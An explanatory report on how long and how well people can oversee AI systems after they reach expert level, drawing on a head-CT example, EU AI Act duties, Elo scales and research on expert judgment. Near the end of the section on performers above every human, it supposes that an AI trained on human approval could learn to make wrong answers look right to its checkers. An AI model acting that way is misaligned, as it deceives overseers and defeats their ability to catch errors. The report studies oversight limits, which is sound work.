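# How Long Humans Can Competently Oversee AI After It Reaches Expert Level

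## The question and the measures it needs

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Most oversight arrangements assume that the overseer knows the work at least as well as the system does. Once a system performs like a trained professional, that assumption is false for much of the profession, and it may become false for everyone if the system keeps improving. How long can people keep checking such a system usefully, and which people can do it?

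The question also matters for AI development, because developers train models partly on human judgments of the models' output, and a judge's mistakes can pass into the next model. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists limited attention, cognitive biases and reasoning flaws among the sources of such mistakes.

Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that looks for acute bleeding in head CT scans. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage, radiologists or emergency doctors act on it, and a senior radiologist audits the results in whatever time the hospital allows. Suppose the tool now reads scans about as well as a typical radiologist in a hospital group that employs forty, three of whom are plainly better than the rest. The service manager has to decide who can still check the tool's readings. A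 few years ago, any of the forty could have done it. Now perhaps half of them read scans less well than the tool, the three best cannot check every scan, and the vendor will release a better version next year.

### Crossing time, checking lag and oversight capacity

The manager first needs to know how long the three radiologists will stay ahead of the tool. The typical radiologist is a domain expert, a trained professional working in their own field, while the three represent top performers, the best few humans in a domain. The crossing time is how long AI takes to get from one stated human level to another. It depends on the distance between the levels and how fast the AI improves. That distance is part of the human range, which runs from some stated low level (novice, average person or competent professional) to the best human performance. If the three are 300 points above their typical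 colleague on some scale and the tool gains 100 points a year, the crossing time is three years. At 600 points a year, it is six months.

A person can still be a useful checker after AI overtakes them. A radiologist who misses more bleeds than an AI tool may still catch some that the tool misses. The checking lag is the period after AI surpasses the best humans at a task during which human checking still improves the results.

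Oversight capacity is how much AI output qualified people can check properly in a given time. If the group produces 600 head scans a day, and each of the three has two hours for checking and takes four minutes a scan, they can check 90 scans, or 15% of the total.

Any of these quantities can be large while another is small. An AI system might go in one month from the level of a typical specialist to well beyond the best at finding the prime factors of very large numbers. The crossing time is then a month, but the checking lag has no obvious end and capacity is close to unlimited, because anyone with a computer can multiply the factors together and see whether they give the original number. A system that predicts which small companies will still exist in ten years might need two decades to overtake the best analysts, and on the day it does, their corrections might already be making the forecasts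 worse. The ground truth, meaning the independently known outcome used to score a correction, isn't available until ten years after the forecast.

Capacity can also fall sharply even if nobody's skill changes. If the hospital group extends the tool to ten times as many scans, the same three people check 1.5% of them.

These quantities affect one another. During the crossing, the number of people who outperform the system falls from many to a few, so capacity may shrink well before the last of them falls behind. A slow crossing gives an institution time to train checkers, but its existing checkers also spend more years relying on the machine. Gaube and colleagues describe this as a central dilemma, in which reduced practice and missing feedback erode the expertise that oversight needs. Deskilling, the loss of unaided skill after a period of relying on a machine, could make the checking lag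 short even if the crossing is long.

### What makes an overseer competent

In this report, a competent overseer is a person whose checking makes the accepted results better than the AI's unchecked results. This definition is based on outcomes rather than job titles, years of training or the right to approve results. It is close to Gaube and colleagues' test of whether oversight makes harm less likely and less severe.

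A little arithmetic shows what follows from it. Let *p* be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the overseer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of the AI's correct answers that the overseer wrongly reverses. Checking reduces the number of errors only if

p × c > (1 − p) × f

Suppose a radiologist checking an AI tool's readings catches 60% of its errors and wrongly reverses 2% of its correct readings. If the tool errs on 50 of every 1,000 scans, the radiologist removes 30 errors and adds 19, leaving 39, and so is a competent overseer. If next year's version errs on 10 of every 1,000, the same radiologist, no less skilled, removes 6 errors and adds about 20, leaving 24. The hospital would then have fewer errors without the check. The check adds more errors than it removes once the tool's error rate falls below about 3.2%.

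The sum counts all errors equally, but a missed haemorrhage can kill, while a false alarm may lead only to a second look. Weighting errors by the harm they do would move the threshold. The sum also assumes that the radiologist keeps catching 60% of errors as the system improves and makes fewer of them. That is probably generous, since the remaining errors may well be harder to see. Competence here belongs to a particular pairing of person and system, so no certificate can establish it permanently.

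Gaube and colleagues grade effective oversight by how demanding it is. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person recognises a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the most demanding grade, the person intervenes on wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone well enough that person and machine together do better than either would alone. While the radiologist is still better than the tool, a check can improve on the tool's results yet fall short of what the radiologist would have achieved unaided. Once the tool is better than the radiologist, any check that improves on the tool's results also beats the radiologist working alone. The checking lag therefore lasts only as long as synergy does.

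Under the framework, a person needs authority to intervene, relevant skill, willingness to act and situation awareness (a correct understanding of what is going on) to oversee an AI competently. The organisation has to supply time and resources, and signs of trouble have to reach the overseer in a form a person can notice and interpret. An overseer can easily lack just one of these. For example, a neuroradiologist who has four minutes a scan but no power to change a report has skill without authority, while a head of department who signs a weekly summary has authority without the skill.

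Time is what institutions most easily overlook. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. Each participant received a sample solution, the points the AI had awarded, and 20 minutes to review two exercises with 41 answers each, which is less than 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as looking for places where the AI tended to award points unjustly, or concentrating on borderline cases. The study gathered experiences in four workshops to design better interfaces, so it is weak evidence on how many grading errors people catch. But it does show how quickly a formal duty to check can exceed people's capacity, even when they know the subject.

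An approver in that position has the right to approve but little else. Gaube and colleagues warn that symbolic oversight creates an illusion of control, and that the overseer may then be blamed for failures instead of the designers or the organisation. Adding overseers does not necessarily solve this. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would be diffused between them.

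### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these needs into legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and AI components in robot-assisted surgery as examples. Under *Article 14*, as amended to July 2026, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own knowledge or the evidence should lead one to reject it. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions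 for some law enforcement and border uses. *Article 26* requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated by other EU safety laws. The head-CT tool, as a medical device, would ordinarily fall under the later date. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the harmonised standards by October 2026.

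Article 14 sets no minimum for an overseer's skill relative to the system's. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, still reads it as a standard of capability, so a person who is present but cannot overturn the output does not satisfy it. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest, adds that a regulator cannot see this capability in the output, and that it decays just when the system is good. A regulator can see procedure, such as whether a company appointed and trained an overseer. But procedure is a poor proxy for competence as defined above, which only a comparison of checked and unchecked results can establish.

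### Elo ratings and other scales of skill

Estimating a crossing time requires a scale on which both people and machines have a place. The best known is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. The difference between two ratings predicts the expected score between two players, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If *D* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score *E* is

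E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Two players with equal ratings each expect 0.5 points per game. With a lead of 400 points, the exponent is −1 and the stronger player expects 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so with a gap of 2,000 points the weaker player expects about 1 point in 100,000 games, the equivalent of one win or two draws. *Basic Rating Formulae*, from the Irish Chess Union (ICU), gives a player's new rating after an event as the old rating plus *K* × (actual score − expected score). The constant *K* limits how far one result can move a rating.

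The formula holds up fairly well where people can test it. *The Elo rating system*, an analysis on the chess news site ChessBase, found 836 games between players exactly 400 points apart, in which the stronger players scored 88.2%. The international chess federation replaces the formula with a table, which gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.92 for that gap and rounds it to 1.00 for any gap above 735 points (FIDE, 2023). A gap of 2,000 points is far too large to measure through direct games, so people estimate it by chaining together players of intermediate strength.

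Chaining works only if skill is transitive, which means roughly that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a predictable margin. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that without this property the estimated ratings depend on who plays whom. So a rating that an AI system earned against other AI systems may not carry over to games against people. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), a study of AI players of the game Hex, notes that adding a constant to every rating changes no prediction, and it sets perfect play at zero. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and only differences between ratings have meaning. This suits the capability gap, which is how much stronger a system is than the person judging it. But an Elo gap predicts who wins a game, not whether the weaker player could spot a bad move by the stronger one.

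Ranks, test scores and output ratios measure other things. A rank shows order but not distance. On the world chess federation's list of July 2015, Magnus Carlsen was first with 2853 points, and the next three players had between 2814 and 2816. He led the second player by at least 37 points, while only 2 points separated second from fourth. A test score depends on which questions the test contains and cannot rise above 100%. An output ratio, such as scans read per hour, compares amounts of work and may not reflect quality at all.

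Suppose a typical radiologist and the best of the forty read the same 1,000 scans. The typical radiologist misreads 50 hard scans, and the best misreads 10 of those 50. We can calculate an Elo figure by treating each scan as a game that a reader wins by being right when the other is wrong.

| Scale | Typical radiologist | Best radiologist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank among the forty | 20th | 1st | 19 places |
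| Accuracy, all scans | 95% | 99% | 4 percentage points |
| Accuracy, 50 hard scans | 0% | 80% | 80 percentage points |
| Errors | 50 | 10 | 5 to 1 |
| Scans per hour | 12 | 15 | 1.25 to 1 |
| Elo, scan by scan | – | – | about 14 points |

The Elo gap is tiny because the two agree on 96% of the scans, and every agreement counts as a draw. On the hard scans, they differ almost as much as possible. Whether the human range in this domain is wide therefore depends on the scale used to measure it.

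The choice affects forecasts too. Say the tool's accuracy rose from 90% to 95% over the past year, and the manager wants to know when it will reach the best radiologist's 99%. If it keeps gaining five percentage points a year, it will get there in about ten months. If it keeps halving its error rate every year, which fits last year's figures equally well, it will take about two years and four months.

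## What laboratory studies show experts can see that novices cannot

In the hospital example, the best of the forty radiologists correctly reads 40 scans that a typical colleague misreads. If the colleague would not recognise those 40 readings as better, they will also be a poor judge of a machine that reads scans as well as the best radiologist. Psychologists have studied both what strong performers see and whether weaker performers can recognise better work.

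### Chess positions and chunks

The Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot began this research in the 1940s by asking players to think aloud while they chose a move. He found almost no difference in how strong and weak players searched. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) summarises his results: masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, and searched to a similar depth. But the masters spent their time on good moves, while weaker players analysed bad ones.

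De Groot did find a large difference in memory. He showed players a position from a real game for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. Masters and grandmasters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares, and players below master level did much worse.

Chase and Simon repeated the test with three players: a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. They used positions from real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, and boards with the pieces scattered at random. The table shows what each player recalled after one look. The random-board figures come from a later review by Gobet and Simon (1996), *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*.

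| Player | Real positions | Random positions | Quieter real positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | about 16 pieces | 2.0 pieces | 81% of pieces |
| Strong amateur | about 8 pieces | 2.5 pieces | 49% of pieces |
| Beginner | about 4 pieces | 3.0 pieces | 33% of pieces |

The master did worse than de Groot's masters on the first set of positions, probably because some came from weaker players' games or were taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces. The master complained that some looked "unreasonable", and did better on nine quieter positions from a puzzle book. The master's advantage disappeared on the random boards, so a better general memory can't explain it.

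Short-term memory holds only a handful of items, even for masters. Chase and Simon propose that a master's items are bigger. A chunk is a familiar group of pieces that a player has stored in long-term memory and recognises as a unit. When players see a chunk, they put a label for it into short-term memory, which takes about two seconds. They then use the label to retrieve the pieces from long-term memory, each in a few tenths of a second.

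The timing of the placements supported this. Pieces that a player put down less than two seconds apart were usually related on the board, for instance because one defended the other. Pieces separated by longer pauses had such relations about as often as chance would predict. The master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4, and over three-quarters of the master's chunks were stock formations such as pawn chains and castled kings.

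Chase and Simon predicted that all players would recall the same number of chunks, but the master averaged 7.7 per position and the beginner 5.3. Later experiments on computer screens suggested fewer and much larger chunks, some with up to 15 pieces. *Expert Memory*, which compared four theories of how chess players remember positions, still concluded that the chunking theory was consistent with most of the evidence.

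Chunks also explain why masters can consider so few moves. A familiar pattern reminds them of the moves that usually work in it, so many bad moves never occur to them. In Chase and Simon's account, fast, unconscious perception replaces the slow reasoning the player once used. An expert overseer may therefore see that something is wrong before being able to say why, which makes the skill hard to write down for a trainee.

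Stronger chess players recall even random positions slightly better than weaker players do. Gobet and Simon gathered 13 experiments, and in all but Chase and Simon's own, the strongest group outperformed the weakest on random positions. The advantage was about one extra piece for every 400 Elo points, compared with about five on real positions. So most of an expert's advantage depends on the material resembling something the expert has seen before. If a strong AI system writes proofs or code in unfamiliar forms, the best human checkers may lose part of their lead over ordinary ones. That is an extrapolation from memory to judgment, which these experiments didn't test.

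### Sorting physics problems

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, found a related difference in physics. They asked eight advanced PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them. Participants could not use pencil or paper while sorting.

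The undergraduates and PhD students both sorted the physics problems into between eight and nine piles on average. The undergraduates sorted by surface features. All eight put two problems about rotating disks together, and seven paired two problems about blocks on an inclined plane. The PhD students paired problems that looked nothing alike but shared an underlying principle, such as conservation of energy or Newton's second law. The PhD students also took longer, at 45 seconds a problem compared with the undergraduates' 30.

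For a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems, some of which involved the same objects but required different laws. Two of the problems differed only in the question at the end. One novice put two problems under conservation of energy because their wording mentioned energy, though both required conservation of momentum. A fourth-year physics student sorted partly by law but also separated problems by objects such as springs. A graduate student used the right three laws but classified four problems differently from the researchers. A professor who had already thought about how to solve the problems classified one differently.

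Later studies found a less sharp divide between experts and novices. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that misleading surface similarities hurt experts too, and that novices could sometimes use principles. Mason and Singh repeated the sorting task with whole classes in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*. Their results differed from the original ones and suggested that expertise varies widely among beginners.

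Still, the sorting task suggests how a weak judge could go wrong. Language models are very good with vocabulary, and someone who sorts by surface features may approve an answer that uses the right terms but applies the wrong principle.

### Whether weaker performers recognise better work

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) reports the best-known experiments on this. In one, 45 Cornell undergraduates took a 20-question test of logical reasoning and then estimated how they had done. The bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put their results at the 62nd. The top quarter scored at the 86th percentile and estimated the 68th.

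Kruger and Dunning also tested how well students could judge other people's work, which bears more directly on oversight. Several weeks after a similar grammar test, they invited back 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top. Each graded five other students' tests by estimating how many answers were right. The top students' grades had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students. The top students' grades were off by about 1.8 questions per test, and the bottom students' by about 3.5. The bottom students didn't lower their opinion of their own work after seeing better work.

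Statisticians and psychologists have since challenged the self-assessment result. The lowest test scores partly reflect bad luck, so the people who get them will tend to look overconfident even if they know their own ability. People near the bottom of a scale also have little room to underestimate themselves, and Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) base their explanation on such limits in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*. If everyone guesses vaguely and somewhat optimistically, the worst performers will be furthest from the truth even if they are no worse than others at judging themselves.

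McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, tested the original explanation on 151 university students and alumni. They measured skill on one set of visual puzzles and self-assessment on another, which removes most of the effect of luck. Participants rated their confidence after each puzzle in the second set. Poor performers were appropriately less confident than good ones, and used the information they had about as well. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that the classic pattern is a statistical artefact.

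These objections largely don't affect the grading result. Kruger and Dunning chose the graders by one score and measured a different skill weeks later, so luck in the first score would tend to shrink the difference between the groups. McIntosh and colleagues also found that poor performers had less information for telling their right answers from their wrong ones. A judge can be modest and well calibrated and still lack the knowledge to assess the work. The grading study's weakness is that it was small, with 36 students from one university marking five tests each, and the difference was only just statistically significant.

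People may fail to recognise work that is much better than their own. In a SmartPlanet interview, *Q&A*, Dunning described experiments in which people graded other students' logic tests. They recognised that a test with 4 of 20 answers right was poor, but they thought that someone with a perfect score had got only 12 or 13 right. Offering them up to $50 for accurate estimates didn't help.

Those figures are about what one would expect if people mark each answer by comparing it with their own. Let *q* be the share of questions the judge would get right and *a* the share the test-taker got right. If each question has five options and mistakes fall evenly on the four wrong ones, the share of answers the judge marks as correct is

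m = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − a) / 4

The first term covers questions that both get right, and the second those where both make the same mistake. A judge who would get 65% right gives the perfect test 13 out of 20 and the poor one 4 out of 20. In Kruger and Dunning's logic test, the average student got 12.9 of 20 right, or about 65%.

In this model the judge can still rank performers on average, but the differences shrink. A system that is right 95% of the time gets a mark of about 62%, and one that is right 80% gets about 54%. With only a few questions, chance could easily reverse that order. An overseer who overrode the system at every disagreement would do worse still, because the accepted answers would then be the overseer's own.

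Adding more judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *On Identifying Human Capital* (Dunning, 2015) warns that relying on the "wisdom of crowds" can mislead an organisation when too few people recognise the best idea. The model assumes that judges have to work out the answer themselves, so it doesn't apply to tasks such as factoring, where checking an answer is far easier than finding it.

### Errors that experts catch and miss

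Mathematical proofs are a harder test of judgment than multiple choice, because a flaw can be in any line. *Mathematicians' validation of proofs* (Weber, 2008) describes a study in which eight undergraduates judged short arguments in number theory and at first did no better than chance. They improved when the interviewer's questions made them reflect. In another study, six of thirteen mathematics majors rejected a flawed proof, but only two did so for sound mathematical reasons. Judged by their verdicts alone, the other four would have looked like competent overseers. Research mathematicians reliably reject proofs with clear mistakes, but they often disagree about proofs whose gaps are open to interpretation.

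Experts miss many errors even in familiar material. In *Slip or fallacy?*, a study of how pianists process wrong notes, participants watched videos of performances and counted the errors. They reported too few in 77% of trials and the right number in only 8%. When they didn't overcount, they missed about 45% of the errors on average. Participants didn't control the pace of the performances, so the result applies more to checking in real time than to careful review.

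Scientific peer reviewers have more time, but they don't seem to do much better. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) sent papers with nine planted major errors to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. On average, the reviewers reported about three. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, examined 10 studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. A short course therefore seems unlikely to make a weak reviewer good at finding errors.

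An institution also has to pick its checkers, and reputation can be a poor way to do it. In *Expert Status and Performance*, experts at a series of workshops predicted how well their colleagues would answer test questions. Their predictions generally followed years of experience, publications and qualifications, but corresponded poorly to how well people actually did. To find the three best radiologists, the hospital would do better to test all forty on scans with known outcomes.

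### The curse of knowledge

Strong performers misjudge other people differently, by overestimating them. In Kruger and Dunning's grammar test, the top quarter estimated their own scores almost exactly, at 16.9 against a true 16.4. But they ranked themselves at the 70th percentile when they were at the 89th, because they assumed other students had found the questions just as easy. After grading five of those students' tests, they raised their estimates of their own rank.

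Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named a closely related bias in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989). Participants who had seen companies' actual earnings had to predict what less informed people had forecast. Their predictions leaned towards the actual earnings, even though they had a financial reason to ignore what they knew. Pamela Hinds found the same kind of error with practical skill in *The Curse of Expertise* (1999). People with more expertise were worse at predicting how long novices would need for a complex task, and they underestimated the time. Attempts to correct the bias had little effect.

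A senior radiologist who decides which scans junior staff can check alone is likely to overestimate what they will notice. An error that looks obvious to the senior may be invisible to the junior, and the junior's checks will then catch very little. Planting known errors and counting how many the junior finds is a safer guide than the senior's opinion.

### How long it takes to produce an expert

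According to Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon, Simon and William Chase proposed in 1973 that a high level of expertise takes 10,000 hours, or about ten years, of intense practice and study. That figure is an average at best, since Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli (2007) surveyed Argentine chess players and found that one had become a master after about 3,000 hours of practice and another after more than 23,000.

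The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that most of the difference between experts and other people comes from deliberate practice, which is effortful work on specific weaknesses, usually with a teacher and immediate feedback. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (1993), Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer compared violinists at a music academy in Berlin. By age 18, the best had practised alone for about 7,400 hours on average, the good ones for about 5,300 and future music teachers for about 3,400.

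In a meta-analysis of 88 studies, Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald (2014) calculated how much of the variance in performance between people was associated with differences in practice. It was about a quarter in games, slightly over a fifth in music and about a fifth in sport, but only 4 or 5% in education and 1% or less in professions. The figure for professions rests on few studies, and good measures of job performance are scarce.

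Ericsson replied that many of the studies had counted activities that weren't deliberate practice. He and Kyle Harwell (2019) reanalysed those that came closer to his definition and estimated that practice explained 29% of the variance in performance, or 61% after correcting for measurement error. The dispute is partly about definitions, but both sides' estimates leave much of the variance unexplained. Another meta-analysis, by Macnamara, David Moreau and Hambrick (2016), found that practice accounted for 18% of the variance in sport overall but only 1% among elite athletes. Practice seems necessary to get near the top, but it doesn't reliably predict who performs best among the people already there.

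An institution can therefore train domain experts on a schedule, but not top performers. Even domain experts take a long time to train. A radiologist in the United States normally spends four years in medical school and at least five more in postgraduate training. A student who starts medical school when a hospital buys an AI tool will qualify at least nine years later, and if the vendor releases a new version each year, it will have released at least nine by then. During a crossing that lasts months or a few years, nearly all competent overseers will be people who were already experts, or well into their training, when it began.

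### Performers above every human

Almost none of these experiments had people judge a performer better than every human. The graders at Cornell assessed fellow students, and Chi and colleagues' main experts were still studying for their doctorates. In each case somebody else, usually the experimenter, knew the right answer and could score the judge against it. When a system surpasses the best people in an open-ended field, there may be no one who knows the right answer.

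The tests also limited how judges could check answers. A student marking a grammar paper couldn't question the person who wrote it, run a program or spend a week on one answer. A mathematician checking an AI system's proof can do all of these, and may therefore follow work that neither they nor any colleague could have produced. But the Cornell students who wrote the grammar answers weren't trying to persuade anyone, whereas an AI system trained on human approval may learn to make its wrong answers look right to the people who check them.

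## How widely skill varies in different domains

How long the best people stay ahead of an improving AI system depends partly on how much better they were than their colleagues. Much of the evidence on this gap comes from psychologists who study hiring, because careful hiring benefits employers most when workers differ a lot in skill.

### Output in ordinary jobs

*Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) compiled studies that counted how much individual workers produced. It grouped jobs by complexity, meaning how much information the worker has to process, and measured the spread of output in each group by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between one worker's output and the mean. The standard deviation was about 19% of mean output in low-complexity jobs such as mail carrier, 32% in medium-complexity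 jobs such as cook, and 48% in high-complexity jobs such as physician. Output varied considerably more in sales jobs, which were reported separately.

If *s* is the standard deviation as a fraction of the mean, a worker one standard deviation above the mean outproduces a worker one standard deviation below it by a factor of

(1 + s) / (1 − s)

With mean output set at 100, the two workers produce 119 and 81 in a low-complexity job, a ratio of about 1.5. In a medium-complexity job they produce 132 and 68, a ratio of 1.9, and in a high-complexity job 148 and 52, a ratio of 2.8. If output follows a bell curve, these workers are at the 84th and 16th percentiles, so neither is especially close to the top or bottom.

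Like a count of scans read per hour, these ratios compare the amount of work and not its quality.

The bell curve also fits badly in the jobs that matter most for oversight. In their review *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd point out that Hunter and colleagues found that output in high-complexity jobs did not look normally distributed. This is to be expected, since a bell curve with a standard deviation of 48% would give about 2% of workers a negative output. A log-normal curve, on which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, avoids this. With the same mean and standard deviation, it gives a ratio of 2.5 between the 84th and 16th percentiles, close to the bell curve's 2.8. The choice of curve matters mainly for estimates of how good the top performers are. A worker at the 99th percentile produces 2.9 times the median on the log-normal curve and 2.1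 times on the bell curve. For the best worker in 10,000, the figures are about 5.4 and 2.8.

### Applicants and people already in the job

The three percentages describe job applicants, who vary more than the people who hold the job. To get them, Hunter and colleagues adjusted the raw figures down for measurement error and up for the effect of hiring. Measurement error makes workers look more different than they are, for instance when a study catches one of them in a bad week. Hiring reduces the variation because employers turn away many of the applicants who would have done worst, an effect psychologists call range restriction. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, note that output would vary more if employers hired everyone who applied.

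A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a hospital group hires half the applicants for a high-complexity job, the middle of the 30 to 70% range that Schmidt and Hunter give as typical. Applicants would produce 100 units on average, with a standard deviation of 48, and a bell curve approximates their output well enough here. If the hospital group could identify the better half perfectly, the people it hired would average 138 units with a standard deviation of 29, or 21% of their mean. The ratio between a good and a poor worker would fall from 2.8 to 1.5.

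No employer chooses that well. Scores on the best combination of tests that Schmidt and Hunter reviewed correlate at 0.65 with later performance. At that accuracy, the people hired average 125 units with a standard deviation of 41, and the ratio is about 2.0.

So the human range in a profession is wider when measured from the average applicant than from the average practitioner, because hiring raises the average while removing few of the best people. An AI system that has just matched a typical practitioner therefore needs to improve less to match the best than the 48% figure suggests.

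### The argument over heavy tails

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, argued that individual performance does not follow a bell curve. They collected 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and tested whether a bell curve or a power law fitted each sample better. A power law has a heavy tail, meaning extreme values are far more common than on a bell curve and account for much of the total.

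The largest group consisted of 490,185 researchers in 54 fields. O'Boyle and Aguinis counted how many papers each had published in their field's top five journals between January 2000 and June 2009. The power law fitted better than a bell curve in every field. In agriculture, a bell curve predicts that about 35 of 25,006 authors would have ten or more papers, but 460 did. Among 3,313 people nominated for Grammy music awards, 64 had more than ten nominations, compared with the 5 a bell curve predicts. But for politicians, measured by how often they won election or how long they served, the power law fitted better in 31 of 42 samples.

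These tests compared a power law with a bell curve, which was a weak alternative. The agriculture authors averaged 1.9 papers with a standard deviation of 2.5, so a bell curve would put more than a fifth of them below zero. The sample also left out everyone who had published nothing in those journals, so even its lowest performers had achieved a considerable amount. Fitting the data better than a bell curve doesn't show that a power law is right. Daniel and Todd warn that power laws are hard to tell apart from log-normal curves in real data, and they have doubts about the statistical methods in this literature.

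Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that the extreme results may have come from the measures. They listed seven conditions a measure should meet before anyone draws conclusions about how performance is distributed. For example, it should reflect what workers do and combine many instances of it. They found that performance was normally distributed on measures they considered suitable. They didn't dispute that the variables in the 2012 study had "vast departures from normality".

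Basketball shows how both sides can be right. O'Boyle and Aguinis found that among 3,932 NBA players, a few scored far more career points than the rest. Beck, Beatty and Sackett looked at points per minute played, which Daniel and Todd list among the measures without a heavy tail. Career points equal points per minute multiplied by total minutes played, and good scorers play more minutes because coaches give them more time on court and their careers last longer.

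The later paper *Cumulative Advantage* (Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues, 2016) used "productivity" to mean countable results, as distinct from how well people carry out their work. It also measured how heavy each distribution's tail was, instead of asking whether the distribution was normal, as the earlier work had. Across 229 datasets, tails were heavier in occupations that gave workers more autonomy and lighter where there was a low ceiling on what one person could produce.

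The results also depend on who does the measuring. Chambers (2016) found that managers' assessments of job performance fitted a bell curve best, while several other indicators had longer upper tails. That could mean that managers discount luck and judge the underlying skill. But O'Boyle and Aguinis excluded supervisors' ratings with good reason, because organisations often tell raters to spread their scores along a bell curve.

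A person who checks AI output judges one piece of work at a time, so skill at checking is more like a rate of performance than a career total. Heavy-tailed career totals are therefore probably a poor guide to how much better the best checkers are than ordinary ones. They are a better guide to who has produced the most work, and perhaps to whom an institution will think of first when it looks for a checker.

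### Scientists and programmers

According to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, the physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the scientific output of a laboratory's top researchers was often at least ten times that of its least productive ones, who were also the most numerous.

More recent data suggest that a tenfold gap of this kind can exist alongside a much smaller gap between typical and outstanding scientists. Daniel and Todd use a model that Sinatra and colleagues (2016) fitted to the records of 2,887 physicists who had all published regularly for at least 20 years. In this model, a physicist at the 99th percentile wrote 3.8 times as many papers as the median physicist. Because the fitted curve is log-normal, the median physicist also wrote 3.8 times as many as one at the 1st percentile, so the ratio between the 99th and 1st percentiles is about 14.

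Citations to those physicists varied more, with the 99th percentile at 7.5 times the median. In the model, a paper's citations are the product of a scientist factor, which stays constant over a career, and a luck factor, which differs from paper to paper. At the 99th percentile, the scientist factor is 2.9 times its median, while the luck factor is 9.4 times its median. One celebrated paper is therefore weak evidence that its author is far more skilled than other specialists, though a long record of well-cited papers is better evidence.

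The top 1% of these physicists wrote about 4.0% of the papers. In medium-complexity jobs such as cooking, where the distribution is close to a bell curve, the top 1% produce about 3.7% of the output. Market outcomes can be far more concentrated. According to 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), about 1% of founders hold 80% of the total equity in a sample of companies from the start-up investor Y Combinator. That share is probably a poor measure of how much better those founders are at judging a business plan.

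The claim that some programmers are ten times as productive as others is famous but disputed, and people who repeat it often mean different things. Daniel and Todd cite a Netflix presentation that puts the best people in creative work at ten times the average but gives no source, and a newspaper report that a Google executive claimed a 300-fold difference in value. They think it is reasonable to say that some software engineers have ten times the output of others. This is a much weaker claim, because it can compare the best engineers with the worst rather than with the average.

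Figures from Hunter and colleagues suggest that a tenfold gap between the best and worst programmers is more plausible than a tenfold gap between the best and the average. If programmers vary as much as other people in high-complexity jobs, and their output follows a log-normal curve, the best of roughly 175 programmers would produce ten times as much as the worst. Only about one in five million would produce ten times as much as the median. A tenfold advantage over the average would therefore require output to vary far more in programming than in those jobs, or a measure of something other than the amount of work, such as the commercial value of a product that the programmer happened to build.

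### Chess players and science specialists

AI Impacts gives the range of human chess ratings as roughly 800 Elo for a beginner to 2,800 for a world champion. The beginner has practically no chance against the champion, but a strong professional rated 2,400 is only 400 points behind. Mathematics contests can separate people just as sharply. Undergraduates who enter the Putnam competition are presumably all good enough at mathematics to want to compete, yet in one year a third of them scored zero and someone scored 100.

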